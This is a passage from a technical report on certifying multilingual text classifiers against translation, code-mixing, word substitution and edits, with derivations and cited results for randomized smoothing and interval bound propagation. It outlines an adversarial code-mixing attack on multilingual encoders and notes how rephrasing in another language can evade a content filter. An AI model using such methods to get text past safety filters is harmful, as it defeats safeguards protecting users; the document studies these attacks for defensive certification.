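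Some decisions don't need a majority, though. By the formula above, a label that wins a unanimous vote on the English sentence still has at least 25% of the vote after a shift of 4.47. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies safety filters that flag an input whenever the share of noisy copies judged unsafe exceeds a low threshold τ. The radius for a flag becomes $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau))$. With τ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the sampling limit rises from 3.81 to 5.09, which would cover the 20-token sentence's shift of 4.47. But the low threshold causes more false alarms, and the larger radius protects only the "unsafe" label. It wouldn't help the inference classifier, which has to choose among three labels.

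The assumption about matching order is harder to repair. The Swahili hypothesis "Inadumu zaidi kuliko silaha ya chuma" could split into seven tokens, matching the seven words of "It lasts longer than a metal weapon". The first four pairs correspond well, but then "a" is paired with "silaha" (weapon), "metal" with "ya" (of), and "weapon" with "chuma" (metal), so δ partly measures the distance between unrelated words. Zhang and colleagues pad every text to a fixed length, which makes the subtraction possible for any two sentences but doesn't align words with their translations.

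### Uniform noise and dimension

Huang and colleagues trained with uniform noise, which draws each coordinate's change from an interval of half-width λ. A certificate based on this noise would cover far less than the Gaussian one. The noisy copies fill a box with sides of length 2λ. A shift by δ moves the box, and the part of it that leaves the old box has at most $\sum_i|\delta_i|/2\lambda$ of the volume. In the worst case the label loses all of that part, so it keeps its majority as long as

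$$\sum_i |\delta_i| < 2\lambda\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) derives this radius as a special case of a general theorem and shows that it can't be improved without more information about the classifier.

Even with $p$ = 1, the sum of the absolute differences must stay below λ. A sentence of 20 tokens with 768 numbers each has 15,360 coordinates, so with λ = 1 the average difference must stay under about 0.000065. If each token moves a distance of 1, spread evenly over its coordinates, each coordinate changes by about 0.036, more than 500 times that limit. The limit is not merely conservative, because after such a shift the old and new boxes share less than $10^{-120}$ of their volume, so votes taken around the English sentence give practically no information about votes around the translation.

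Gaussian noise allows far larger changes than uniform noise when the change is spread over many coordinates. With σ = 1, a radius of 3.81 allows all 15,360 numbers to change by 0.031 at once, which is still slightly less than the 0.036 in the example.

Yang and colleagues prove that better noise can't remove the limit for any method that uses only the label's share of the vote, provided that the noise leaves distant inputs distinguishable. With $d$ coordinates, the change that such a method can certify in every coordinate at once shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, while the certifiable Euclidean distance doesn't grow with $d$. A longer sentence therefore makes δ longer without making the radius larger. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) derives upper limits for uniform noise and notes that widening the noise to compensate may seriously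 harm the classifier. A method could avoid this limit by measuring more about the base classifier than its vote share. Yang and colleagues mention an existing algorithm that does this, but it is about 100 times slower.

### One vector for the whole sentence

Adding the noise to a single vector for the whole sentence avoids the problem of unequal lengths. That vector can be the start marker's vector or the average of all the tokens' final vectors (mean pooling).

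Averaging also makes δ shorter. If 20 tokens each move by a distance of 1 in unrelated directions, their average moves by about 1/√20, or 0.22. If they all move in the same direction, the average moves by the full 1. Averaging therefore reduces differences specific to individual words but preserves any shift the words share.

It is cheap as well, since the encoder runs once and only the classification layer has to process the 100,000 noisy copies. But if that layer is linear, there is no reason to smooth it. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier changes none of its predictions, and that the true certified radius is simply the distance from the input to the decision boundary. For a classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$, that distance is

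$$\frac{|w^{\top}x+b|}{\|w\|},$$

which takes one line of code and no sampling. Smoothing a pooled vector is useful only when the classification layer is more complicated than this.

Pooling also discards information. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) compares languages by their averaged representations and, separately, by how the tokens of each sentence lie relative to one another. In multilingual models, the averages barely differ among languages, but the arrangements of tokens differ clearly. A classifier that uses only the average avoids those differences, which helps transfer, but it may also miss arrangements that carry meaning. The two PAWS-X phrases about flights between New York and Florida contain the same words, and a ball wide enough to include a translation of one could easily include the other.

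### How far apart translations are

The displacement of 1 per token was only an illustration. Researchers have measured the displacement of whole sentences, including for some encoders in current use. In *Do Multilingual Encoders Produce Language-Consistent Semantic IDs?*, Bohra and Bohra (2026) machine-translated 20,000 English Amazon product listings into Spanish and Japanese. They compared E5-large, an encoder designed for search, with LaBSE, which was trained to place translations close together.

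They report cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. All their vectors have length 1, so the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. Converted in this way, their averages give the following root-mean-square distances:

| Encoder | English to Spanish | English to Japanese | English to a light rewording | Two random listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
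| E5-large | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| LaBSE | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.17 |

By these figures, translation moves a listing about three to four times as far as a light rewording in English does. Certification depends just as much on the distance between random listings, because the certified balls of two inputs with different labels can't overlap, so their radii add up to no more than the distance between the inputs. In E5's space, two typical listings with different labels and equal radii could each have a radius of at most 0.35, but their Spanish translations are typically 0.40 away. No pointwise certificate, from smoothing or any other method, could cover both translations with balls around the English vectors. In LaBSE's space the limit is 0.58, just above the typical translation distances of 0.54 and 0.57. LaBSE's translations are therefore easier to certify, even though they lie further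 from the originals.

These distances are averages over long product descriptions, and shorter sentences could behave differently. They may also partly reflect translation errors, although a second translation system gave a similar cosine distance for Spanish (0.081, against 0.076 for the first system in the same comparison).

Bohra and Bohra also tested how such displacements affect a discrete decision. Their system replaces each embedding with a code of three numbers, each from 0 to 255, using boundaries it learns from a set of listings. When it learned them from English listings alone, 67.6% of Spanish translations and 64.3% of Japanese ones kept the first number of the English code. When it learned them from a mixture with 10% Spanish and 10% Japanese, these shares fell to 28.3% and 7.7%. The encoder was the same both times, so the boundaries had changed but the distances hadn't. A classifier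 choosing among three labels would probably change its decision less often than a system choosing among 256 values. Still, the result shows that we can't judge from the distance alone whether a translation will change the decision, because that also depends on the radius within which the decision stays the same.

The direction of a displacement matters too. With the mixed data, translation into Spanish changed some part of the code in 98.1% of cases, compared with 75.6% when the English vector was moved equally far in a random direction and 97.6% when it was moved equally far towards another product. Testing a classifier with random noise may therefore overstate its robustness to translation. A smoothing certificate avoids this problem because its radius holds in every direction.

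Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, compared sentences in 12 African languages, including Swahili, using three encoders built for African languages. They warn that raw cosine similarity can mislead when an encoder places all its vectors in a narrow cone, because even unrelated sentences then score as similar. So they measured the gap between the average similarity of true translations and that of arbitrary sentence pairs. The encoder with the largest average gap, only 0.035, had the worst transfer results of the three on named-entity recognition, the task of finding names and dates in text. Within each encoder, language pairs with a larger gap tended to transfer better, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.41 over nine combinations of encoder and task.

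### The offset between languages

If part of the difference between two languages is the same for every sentence, a system could subtract it, and the certificate would have to cover only the rest. Write $m$ for the average difference between the two languages and $r_x$ for what remains in sentence $x$, so that $\delta_x = m + r_x$. The remainders average to zero, so the squared lengths add up:

$$\text{mean}\,\|\delta_x\|^2 = \|m\|^2 + \text{mean}\,\|r_x\|^2.$$

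Much of the evidence for such an offset comes from mBERT. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) tests this directly by estimating $m$ from 5,000 sentence pairs, adding it to each sentence's vector, and checking whether the nearest vector in the other language belongs to the right translation. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) applies the idea to words. Subtracting one language's vector and adding another's recovers a large portion of the word translations available from mBERT, and works especially well between related languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. In *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), subtracting each language's mean makes it much harder to identify a sentence's language from its vector.

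Estimating the offset doesn't require translations. *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2020) estimates the centre of each of 19 languages by averaging the vectors of 5,000 Wikipedia sentences, and the difference between two centres serves as $m$. This would be practical for Swahili, but if the Swahili sentences cover different topics from the English ones, the estimate will include that difference too. *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (2020) treats such averages as approximations that leave an error. That error can increase the distance the certificate has to cover by as much as the error's own length.

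For the certificate to work for E5, the offset would have to bring the typical remainder below the limit of 0.35. That means accounting for at least 24% of the mean squared difference in Spanish and 46% in Japanese. It is unclear whether it does. A linear classifier can identify the language of an E5 vector with 99.9% accuracy, which suggests a consistent shift but doesn't give its length. Bohra and Bohra report a large "shared offset" for E5, but it is common to the vectors in general, so subtracting one vector from another cancels it. For mBERT, a constant offset is certainly not the whole difference. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* finds that a projection learned from a fairly small set of translations matches sentences across languages much better than subtracting the means does.

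Smoothing can also make use of an offset without subtracting it, by adding more noise in that direction than in others. Zhang and colleagues vary the noise by direction to enlarge their certificates for text, though not for a change of language. Let $a$ be the length of δ along $m$ and $b$ its length at right angles to $m$, with noise levels $\sigma_m$ and σ. Rescaling the axes in the Gaussian theorem gives the condition

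$$\frac{a^2}{\sigma_m^2} + \frac{b^2}{\sigma^2} < \Phi^{-1}(p)^2.$$

Suppose E5's Spanish difference of 0.40 consists of 0.30 along the offset and 0.27 perpendicular to it (an invented split). With a noise level of 0.1 in every direction, $p$ would have to exceed 0.99997, which 100,000 samples cannot establish. Raising the noise along the offset to 0.3 lowers the requirement to 0.998. This works only if the classifier can ignore that direction, as it should if the direction encodes only the language. Subtracting the offset would lower the requirement slightly further, but the system would then need the input's language to be identified.

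### When the translation is already available

All of these calculations use the length of δ, and measuring it requires running the encoder on the translation. Running the classification layer too takes almost no extra compute and shows directly whether the label changed, so the radius is unnecessary. Without the translation, δ is unknown, so we can't tell whether it fits inside the radius. This objection seems decisive for one sentence and one translation.

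A possible reply is to measure δ on a sample of translated sentences and apply the result to new ones. Suppose that the sentences in each of 1,000 English–Swahili pairs are less than 0.5 apart. We can then be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of pairs drawn the same way are that close. This means that at most 0.3% of pairs could have an English sentence with a certified radius of 0.5 or more and a translation that gets a different label. An advantage of this argument is that it needs no labelled Swahili data.

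But a simpler test is to run the classifier on both sentences of each of the same 1,000 pairs and count how often the labels agree. If they agree in 950 pairs, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on agreement for similar pairs is 93.7%, and computing it requires no noise or radii. The count also includes translations that lie outside the radius but keep their label, which could easily be the majority. The distances depend only on the encoder, so one set of measurements could serve every classifier built on it, but this saves little because running a classifier on 1,000 pairs takes little compute.

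Certified radii might also help developers decide which inputs to check first. For example, a developer could start by sending English sentences with small radii to a human translator. This would be a rule of thumb rather than a guarantee, and ordinary confidence scores might work equally well, since for a fixed noise level the radius depends only on how unanimous the vote is.

A certificate is probably most useful against someone who chooses the wording on purpose. A person trying to get a threat past a content filter can rephrase it in Swahili until one version gets through. A high rate of agreement on ordinary translations offers no protection against this, because the person is looking for the exceptions. A certificate would rule out any exception inside its ball. But to use it, the developers would have to prove a limit on how far from the original the encoder can place any faithful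 translation, which they can't do from a sample of translations.

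## Can word replacement and editing be certified across languages?

In principle, a certificate can cover replacing words with their dictionary translations, but it can't usefully cover a full translation. These certificates count changed words instead of measuring distances between vectors, so they don't depend on where the encoder places a translation. Their perturbation sets also consist of actual text that a program can write out. But a full translation changes nearly every word, and a classifier whose answer stays the same under that many arbitrary changes has very little left to base the answer on.

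### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) smooths a classifier by replacing words at random. Each word has a perturbation set of up to 100 related words, including the word itself. The system makes many copies of a text, replaces every word in each copy with a random member of its set, and takes the majority label. The attacker may replace any or all of the words with close synonyms from a separate list.

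The certificate depends on how much the sets overlap. Suppose the attacker changes "film" to "movie". If each word has a set of 100 and the two sets share 95 words, then 95% of the random replacements for one are equally likely replacements for the other. Write $q_i$ for this overlap at word $i$, taking the synonym that shares the least. At least a share $q_1q_2\cdots q_L$ of the random copies of an $L$-word text are then equally likely copies of the attacked text. Only the remaining copies can vote differently, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than

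$$D = 1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_L.$$

In the worst case the leading label loses $D$ and the runner-up gains $D$. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ for their shares of the vote, the prediction is safe if

$$p_A - p_B > 2D.$$

For example, the three-word review "the film dragged" might have the following invented overlaps. "The" has no synonyms, so its overlap is 1, while "film" has an overlap of 0.95 and "dragged" 0.8. The product is 0.76 and $D$ is 0.24, so certification requires the leading label to be more than 48 points ahead. If "negative" wins by 80% to 20%, it keeps at least 56% after any attack and the prediction is certified. If it wins by 70% to 30%, it could drop to 46%, so there is no certificate. Ye and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone cannot give tighter limits.

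Certifying a long text requires almost perfect overlap. If every word in a 231-word review had an overlap of 0.99, $D$ would be about 0.90, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough for certification. The method works on such reviews because many overlaps are exactly 1. The researchers link words through chains of synonyms, and all words in a linked group of fewer than 100 share the whole group as their set.

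On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, Ye and colleagues reached 87.35% certified accuracy with BERT. An ordinary BERT got 91% right on the same task, but only 20.1% under a synonym attack. The results depend heavily on the size of the sets. With a smaller network, sets of up to 20 words gave 88.5% ordinary accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy, while sets of up to 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%. Sets of up to 1,000 narrowed the gap to 2.4 points, but ordinary accuracy fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%.

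### Sets from a bilingual dictionary

This derivation applies the theorem to translation and is not a published result. If "cat", the French "chat" and the Swahili "paka" all have the same set, containing all three words, and every other dictionary entry is treated the same way, then every overlap is 1 and $D$ is 0. "This is a cat" and "ceci est un chat" then produce the same random copies, such as "ceci is un paka", in the same proportions. The smoothed classifier therefore gives both sentences the same label, regardless of the base classifier's behavior or how narrow the vote is.

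A guarantee that needs no margin is a reason for suspicion, because a program could get the same guarantee by replacing every word with the English member of its set and running an ordinary English classifier on the result. The prediction is stable because the classifier receives the same English word whichever language the original came from. This is a legitimate way to build a classifier, but its errors now come from the dictionary, and the certificate doesn't account for them.

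The cat example contains one such error, because "chat" is also an English word for a conversation. Sets that share a word must merge to be identical, so "cat" ends up in the same set as "talk" and "discussion", and the classifier can't tell "a long cat" from "a long talk". Labelling each word with its language would separate these two meanings, but it wouldn't help with "paka", which in Swahili means both a cat and to smear or paint. Across 15 languages, chains of shared words could join a large part of the vocabulary. The fall in accuracy with sets of up to 1,000 English words gives some idea of how harmful that would be.

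The sets can overlap only partly, with some replacements for "chat" about cats and some about talking, but the overlap must be high for every word. If a single word has an overlap of 0.5, $D$ is at least 0.5 and the required lead exceeds 100 points, which no vote can reach. In a ten-word sentence with equal overlaps, each must be above 0.93 for certification to be possible.

Inflection causes worse errors in Swahili, because a verb includes its subject, tense and negation in one word. "Inadumu" means "it lasts", "ilidumu" means "it lasted" and "haidumu" means "it doesn't last". A dictionary lists only the stem, "-dumu". A program that puts every form of the stem into one set certifies that a hypothesis and its negation get the same label, which is wrong for almost any inference pair that isn't neutral. Separating the forms requires software that analyses Swahili verbs, and the English side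 of each entry is then a phrase such as "it doesn't last".

SAFER replaces each word with one other word and keeps the sentence's length and word order, so it cannot handle translations that change either. For example, "This is a cat" has four words, but its Swahili translation, "Huyu ni paka", has three and no article, so it lies outside the English sentence's perturbation set.

### Tan and Joty's code-mixing attack

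Dictionary sets describe code-mixing much better than they describe translation. People in multilingual societies often put words or phrases from one language into sentences that follow the grammar of another, especially in text messages and on social media. A set that contains "this is a paka" therefore covers a sentence someone might type.

In *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, Tan and Joty (2021) attacked multilingual encoders with sentences that mix languages. They started from English XNLI pairs and built the replacements in two ways. The first looks up each word in bilingual dictionaries and, to avoid wrong senses, keeps a candidate only if it also appears in a translation of the whole sentence. The second uses statistical word-matching software to align the English sentence with its translations, then extracts matching phrases as replacements. For example, "We didn't know where the people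 were traveling to" becomes "We didn't know where les gens allaient", and the model's answer changes from entailment to neutral.

The attack then works through the sentence one position at a time, trying the candidates at each and keeping whichever raises the model's loss the most. It needs only the model's outputs.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the phrase attack on XNLI:

| Encoder | Unmixed text | Random mixing | Attack |
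|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 |
| XLM-R, smaller version | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 |
| XLM-R, larger version | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 |

The first column averages over all 15 languages, but the attacked sentences were originally in English, where these models do better. The real drop in score is therefore larger than the table shows. Random mixing lowers the larger XLM-R's score by about five points from the same average, so the model handles typical mixtures fairly well but fails on the worst ones.

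Some of the attacked sentences probably changed meaning. Tan and Joty found that the alignment software often matched "the" with a Chinese possessive particle, and they say it can't guarantee that a sentence keeps its sense. The filtered dictionary attack is less prone to this problem, but it still cut the larger XLM-R's accuracy from 81.1% to 28.3% across 13 languages. Tan and Joty left out Swahili and Urdu for lack of suitable dictionaries, which is also a practical problem for dictionary certificates. When they machine-translated the test set to reach 31 languages, the filtered attack cut accuracy to 8.8%. The number of candidate replacements seems to matter more than wrong senses do.

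The script also matters. People who mix Hindi into English usually type the Hindi in Latin letters. Under an attack that mixed only these two languages, the larger XLM-R scored 61.4% when the Hindi was in its own script and 42.0% when it was in Latin letters. Hindi words in Latin letters often have no standard spelling, so a dictionary would have to list many spellings or miss some.

### Accuracy under attack as an upper limit

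The attack results limit what anyone could certify, because each attack that succeeds within the perturbation set identifies an input that has no valid certificate. Written out,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the worst attack} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any attack tried}.$$

No method can certify accuracy above 8.18% for the larger XLM-R against this set of phrase replacements. A more thorough search could only lower the limit.

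The limit applies to one model and one perturbation set, so it doesn't apply to a smoothed classifier built from XLM-R, which is a different model. With synonym replacement, ordinary BERT has 20.1% accuracy under attack, while smoothed BERT has 87.35% certified accuracy. Code-mixing might show a similar gap. If every phrase and its translations shared one identical set, certified accuracy would equal the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy. The classifier's votes would come from randomly mixed sentences, on which the larger XLM-R gets about 75% right, so a certified accuracy near that level seems possible. This is the report's own rough estimate, and it is optimistic because Tan and Joty took their phrases from translations of each test sentence, whereas a deployed system would have to find the right set for whatever the user typed.

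They instead tried adversarial training on the smaller XLM-R. Their method translates each English training example into two randomly chosen languages, swaps about half of the phrases, and adds nine such copies to the training data. Because it trains on machine translations, this isn't zero-shot transfer.

| Test of the smaller XLM-R | English training | Full translations | Mixed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
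| Unmixed text | 74.06 | 77.25 | 77.10 |
| Sentences from the earlier attack | 3.53 | 29.44 | 50.21 |
| New attack, all XNLI languages | 3.53 | 7.04 | 12.63 |
| New attack, Swahili only | 38.54 | 50.53 | 58.58 |
| New attack, Indonesian and Filipino | 24.83 | 33.23 | 38.16 |

The improvement extends to Indonesian and Filipino, which the training didn't include. But the trained model scored 50.2% on the old attack sentences and only 12.6% when the attack could search for new ones. Rerunning only the old sentences would have overestimated its robustness by a factor of four. All of these encoders date from 2020 or earlier. Newer ones may well hold up better, but testing them with attacks would again give only an upper limit on their robustness.

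### Random deletion

Certificates for edit distance do not use a dictionary. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) certifies that a prediction stays the same under any $r$ edits. The system makes thousands of copies of the text, randomly deletes most of the words in each, and takes the majority label.

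Deleting words protects against insertions and substitutions too. Suppose an attacker changes $r$ words. In any copy where the deletion happens to remove all $r$ of them, nothing is left of the attack. If the system deletes each word with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^r$, so no label's vote share can change by more than $1-p^r$. That is SAFER's formula with $p$ as the overlap of each changed word, and the lead again has to be more than twice the possible change. Insertions and deletions turn out to be no worse than substitutions, and solving for $r$ gives the certified radius

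$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p}\!\left(1 - \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}\right)\right\rfloor.$$

Even a unanimous vote satisfies this only while $p^r$ is at least ½. The radius therefore can't exceed 3 edits when the system deletes 80% of the words, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested the method on five English datasets, with a version of BERT called RoBERTa as the base classifier. The last column here comes from the formula:

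| Dataset and task | Mean words | Words deleted | Accuracy | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, topic | 38 | 80% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 231 | 90% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| SpamAssassin, spam | 228 | 90% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews, satire | 385 | 95% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

A classifier can recognise spam from a tenth of the words, which is impressive. But the certified radii are small, at most about 5% of the average text length in any dataset. Film reviews have the smallest radii relative to their length, probably because a single "not" or adjective can decide the sentiment.

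Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the deletion rate for longer texts so that roughly the same number of words remains at any length. A system that keeps 23 words of a 230-word message also keeps about 23 words of a 1,000-word one, deleting 97.7%. On four English datasets, this increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered accuracy by at most two points. They also report that the number of texts inside the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by several million, so this growth amounts to about five more edits. Short texts gain the least because the deletion rate has a fixed minimum, which already applies to most of them.

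### From "this is a cat" to "ceci est un chat"

Turning the English sentence into the French one takes four substitutions. The limit is 3 at a deletion rate of 80% and 6 at 90%, so a certificate could in principle cover the change at the higher rate.

The certificate would be worthless. At a deletion rate of 90%, about 66% (0.9⁴) of the copies lose all four words, so the majority label is always the one that the base classifier gives to an empty text. The same is true of every other text of up to six words, such as "this is a dog" or "nobody likes rain". The certificate holds because the smoothed classifier gives all these texts the same label.

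When a text and its translation have no words in common, their edit distance is the length of the longer one. Any other text of that length or shorter is at most as far from the original, since it can be reached by replacing, adding or deleting words. A certificate that covers the translation therefore requires the classifier to give the same label to every text up to that length, in any language and on any subject. This follows from the definition of edit distance, so it applies to every certification method, however much computing the method uses. Translations that keep names and numbers are slightly closer to the original, but a certificate that covers them still covers sentences with the same names and numbers that say the opposite.

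Edit certificates are much better suited to light code-mixing in long texts. If a spam message of 228 words has a certified radius of 6, the sender can replace any six words with Swahili ones and the filter will still flag it. The certificate doesn't require a Swahili dictionary, and it treats misspellings and Hindi written in Latin letters like any other replacement word.

### Word order

Zhang and colleagues, whose *Text-CRS* certifies four kinds of edit separately, have a certificate for reordering. They divide the positions in a text into random groups, shuffle the words within each group, and take a vote over many shuffles. The size of a reordering is the total number of places that all the words move, and the certified radius is

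$$R = \lambda\,(p_A - p_B),$$

where λ grows with the size of the groups and is at most the length of the text.

Putting "metal weapon" in Swahili order, with "weapon" first, moves two words one place each, for a total of 2. Moving a verb from second place to the end of a ten-word sentence, as translation into Japanese or Hindi might require, moves the verb eight places and eight other words one place each, for a total of 16. The radius for a ten-word text can't be more than 10, so the formula doesn't cover even this one move.

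Their strongest setting shuffles the whole text, which makes the guarantee much wider than the formula suggests. Fully shuffling a sentence produces the same copies with the same probabilities as fully shuffling any reordering of it, so the vote shares are identical. As with the dictionary sets, the certificate holds because smoothing removes the difference before the text is classified. In this setting, certified accuracy with BERT was 94.4% on news topics, 93.8% on Amazon reviews and 91.8% on IMDB, so those tasks evidently depend very little on word order. But the same classifier couldn't tell apart the two PAWS-X phrases about flights between New York and Florida.

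One could combine full shuffling with dictionary sets, though this is also this report's own suggestion and appears to be untested. The guarantee would cover any translation that replaces each word with one of its dictionary equivalents, in any order. The classifier would have to choose a label based on an unordered bag of dictionary entries. That might be enough to sort news by topic or flag spam, but it couldn't work for inference, because "the dog bit the man" doesn't imply "the man bit the dog."

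Added or dropped words, such as the articles Swahili leaves out, would still be a problem. Zhang and colleagues certify insertions and deletions by treating them partly as reorderings. Inserting a word at the front of an $n$-word text pushes the other words back by a total of about $2(n-1)$ places, which exceeds the largest possible radius once $n$ is above 2. This is probably why Huang, Marchant and colleagues calculate that Text-CRS guarantees an edit distance of zero for any text longer than two words.

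### Words, tokens and bytes

An edit budget also covers different amounts of text in different languages, depending on the unit. In the experiments with deletion smoothing, the unit is a word separated by spaces. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so a whole sentence would count as one word, and the system would either keep or delete all of it.

Counting the model's own tokens avoids that problem but treats languages unequally. Multilingual tokenizers learn their vocabularies mostly from languages with a lot of text and split words from other languages into more pieces. If an English word is one token and its equivalent in another language is three, a radius of 6 tokens covers replacing six words in English but only two in the other language. The difference can be larger in tokenizers that fall back on bytes. In the standard encoding, "cat" takes 3 bytes and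 its Hindi equivalent, "बिल्ली", takes 18, so six byte edits are enough to rewrite the English word twice but only a third of the Hindi one.

A higher deletion rate could offset some of this, because the text now has more tokens. But a third of a word carries less information than a whole word, so the classifier would need to keep more tokens to perform as well.

Characters are a better unit for related languages that share an alphabet. "This is a cat" becomes "ceci est un chat" in nine character edits, because the two sentences share several letters and all three spaces. A deletion rate of 95% allows a radius of 13 but leaves an average of 0.65 characters of the English sentence, and more than half of the copies are empty.

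Developers can avoid the inequality between tokenizers by counting and deleting whole words instead of the model's tokens, then letting the model tokenize whatever remains. Languages that don't mark word boundaries need a separate program to find them. Even then, a single edit can change the meaning more in one language than in another. Replacing "Inadumu" with "Haidumu" reverses the meaning of the Swahili hypothesis in one substitution, while the English version takes at least two edits, from "It lasts" to "It doesn't last".

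## Can a verifier prove a region that contains translations?

A verifier can prove that a small classifier gives one label throughout a region that contains a sentence and several of its translations. The proof doesn't show that a new translation will fall inside the region, or that sentences with other meanings will fall outside it. It also covers only the classifier, because verifiers can't yet handle a whole multilingual encoder.

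Unlike randomized smoothing, deterministic verification certifies the network itself and uses no random samples. The verifier encloses a set of inputs in a simple shape, such as a box, then calculates a shape for each layer that contains all of that layer's possible outputs. If the same label has the highest score everywhere in the last shape, the network predicts that label for every input in the first shape.

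### Interval bound propagation by hand

With boxes, the method is called interval bound propagation, and it needs only a lowest and a highest value for each number. Take a network with the input (2, 1), and let each coordinate move by up to 1, so that $x_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2. The first layer computes a sum and a difference and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

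$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1-x_2).$$

The second layer computes the lead of label A over label B, $m = h_1 - h_2 + 1$. At the original input, $h_1$ is 3 and $h_2$ is 1, so A leads by 3.

Over the whole box, the sum lies between 1 and 5, so $h_1$ does too. The difference lies between −1 and 3, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 3 after the ReLU. The lowest possible lead is therefore 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. Since this is negative, the verifier can't prove that A wins.

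In fact A leads by at least 1 everywhere in the box. The calculation combined the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 1$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 3$, and no input satisfies both. A smaller box reduces the error from such impossible combinations. If each coordinate moves by at most 0.5, the same steps give a lead of at least 1 and the proof succeeds. For this network, interval bounds can prove the label for movements below 0.75, although it holds for movements up to 1.5.

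The slack compounds with depth. Without the ReLU, applying the sum-and-difference step twice turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(2x_1, 2x_2)$, so the true ranges double. Interval arithmetic doubles its ranges at each step, so they quadruple. After 12 steps, they are 64 times as wide as the true ranges.

A complete verifier avoids the slack by splitting the problem into cases. Here it would treat $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 < x_2$ separately, since the network is linear in each case and the exact minimum is easy to find. But each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so 128 such neurons could require $2^{128}$ cases.

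### Word and character substitutions

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applied interval bounds to text. Each word has up to eight allowed substitutes, and the box for a word runs from their lowest to their highest value in each coordinate. The median film review in the paper's data has $10^{31}$ possible versions, and one pass through the network covers them all.

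Ordinary training produces networks for which these bounds are useless. The researchers therefore added the upper bound on the worst-case loss to the quantity that training minimises. These are their results in per cent for film reviews (IMDB) and for SNLI, an English inference dataset in which they varied only the hypothesis:

| Model and task | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
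|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, IMDB | Standard | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | Random substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | Bound minimised | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| LSTM (reads word by word), IMDB | Bound minimised | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| Attention model, SNLI | Standard | 40.3 | 1.4 |
| Attention model, SNLI | Bound minimised | 73.7 | 72.4 |

With the new training, the certified accuracy is within two points of the accuracy under attack, so it can understate the true robust accuracy only slightly. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. But the training lowered the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%.

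A box lets every word change at once, which is wasteful if an attacker can change only a few. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, use a tighter shape for up to $k$ changed words or characters. They take every version of the sentence with a single change, move each one $k$ times as far from the original, and enclose the results. If $d_1,\dots,d_k$ are the displacements that $k$ changes cause in the sentence's vector $x$, then

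$$x + d_1 + \dots + d_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\,(x + k\,d_j),$$

so the changed sentence is an average of $k$ corners and must lie inside. They trained shallow convolutional networks against up to three changes and tested them against as many as six. With up to three typing errors, the short sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." already has 2,951 versions, even if each wrong letter must be near the right one on the keyboard.

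Neither shape suits translation, because both keep the number of words fixed and most translations change it. Even a word-for-word translation of a 20-word sentence would need $k = 20$, and the second shape would then include points where one word has moved 20 times as far as any real substitute would move it.

### Transformers

These models are all tiny, with around 100,000 parameters by Casadio and colleagues' count, and none is a transformer, the type of network behind mBERT and XLM-R. A transformer's attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. The layer computes the weights by multiplying vectors, so both factors in each product are uncertain. Interval bounds also don't account for the weights adding up to 1. If 20 tokens have scores anywhere between −1 and 1, a single weight can reach 0.28, but interval arithmetic allows all 20 to be that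 high at once, for a total of 5.6.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first verifier for these networks. It bounds each neuron with linear formulas in the inputs rather than with two fixed numbers. In the example above, $h_1$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2$, and $h_2$ never exceeds $\tfrac34(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$, the straight line between the ends of the ReLU's range. The lead is therefore at least

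$$\tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac74 x_2 + \tfrac14,$$

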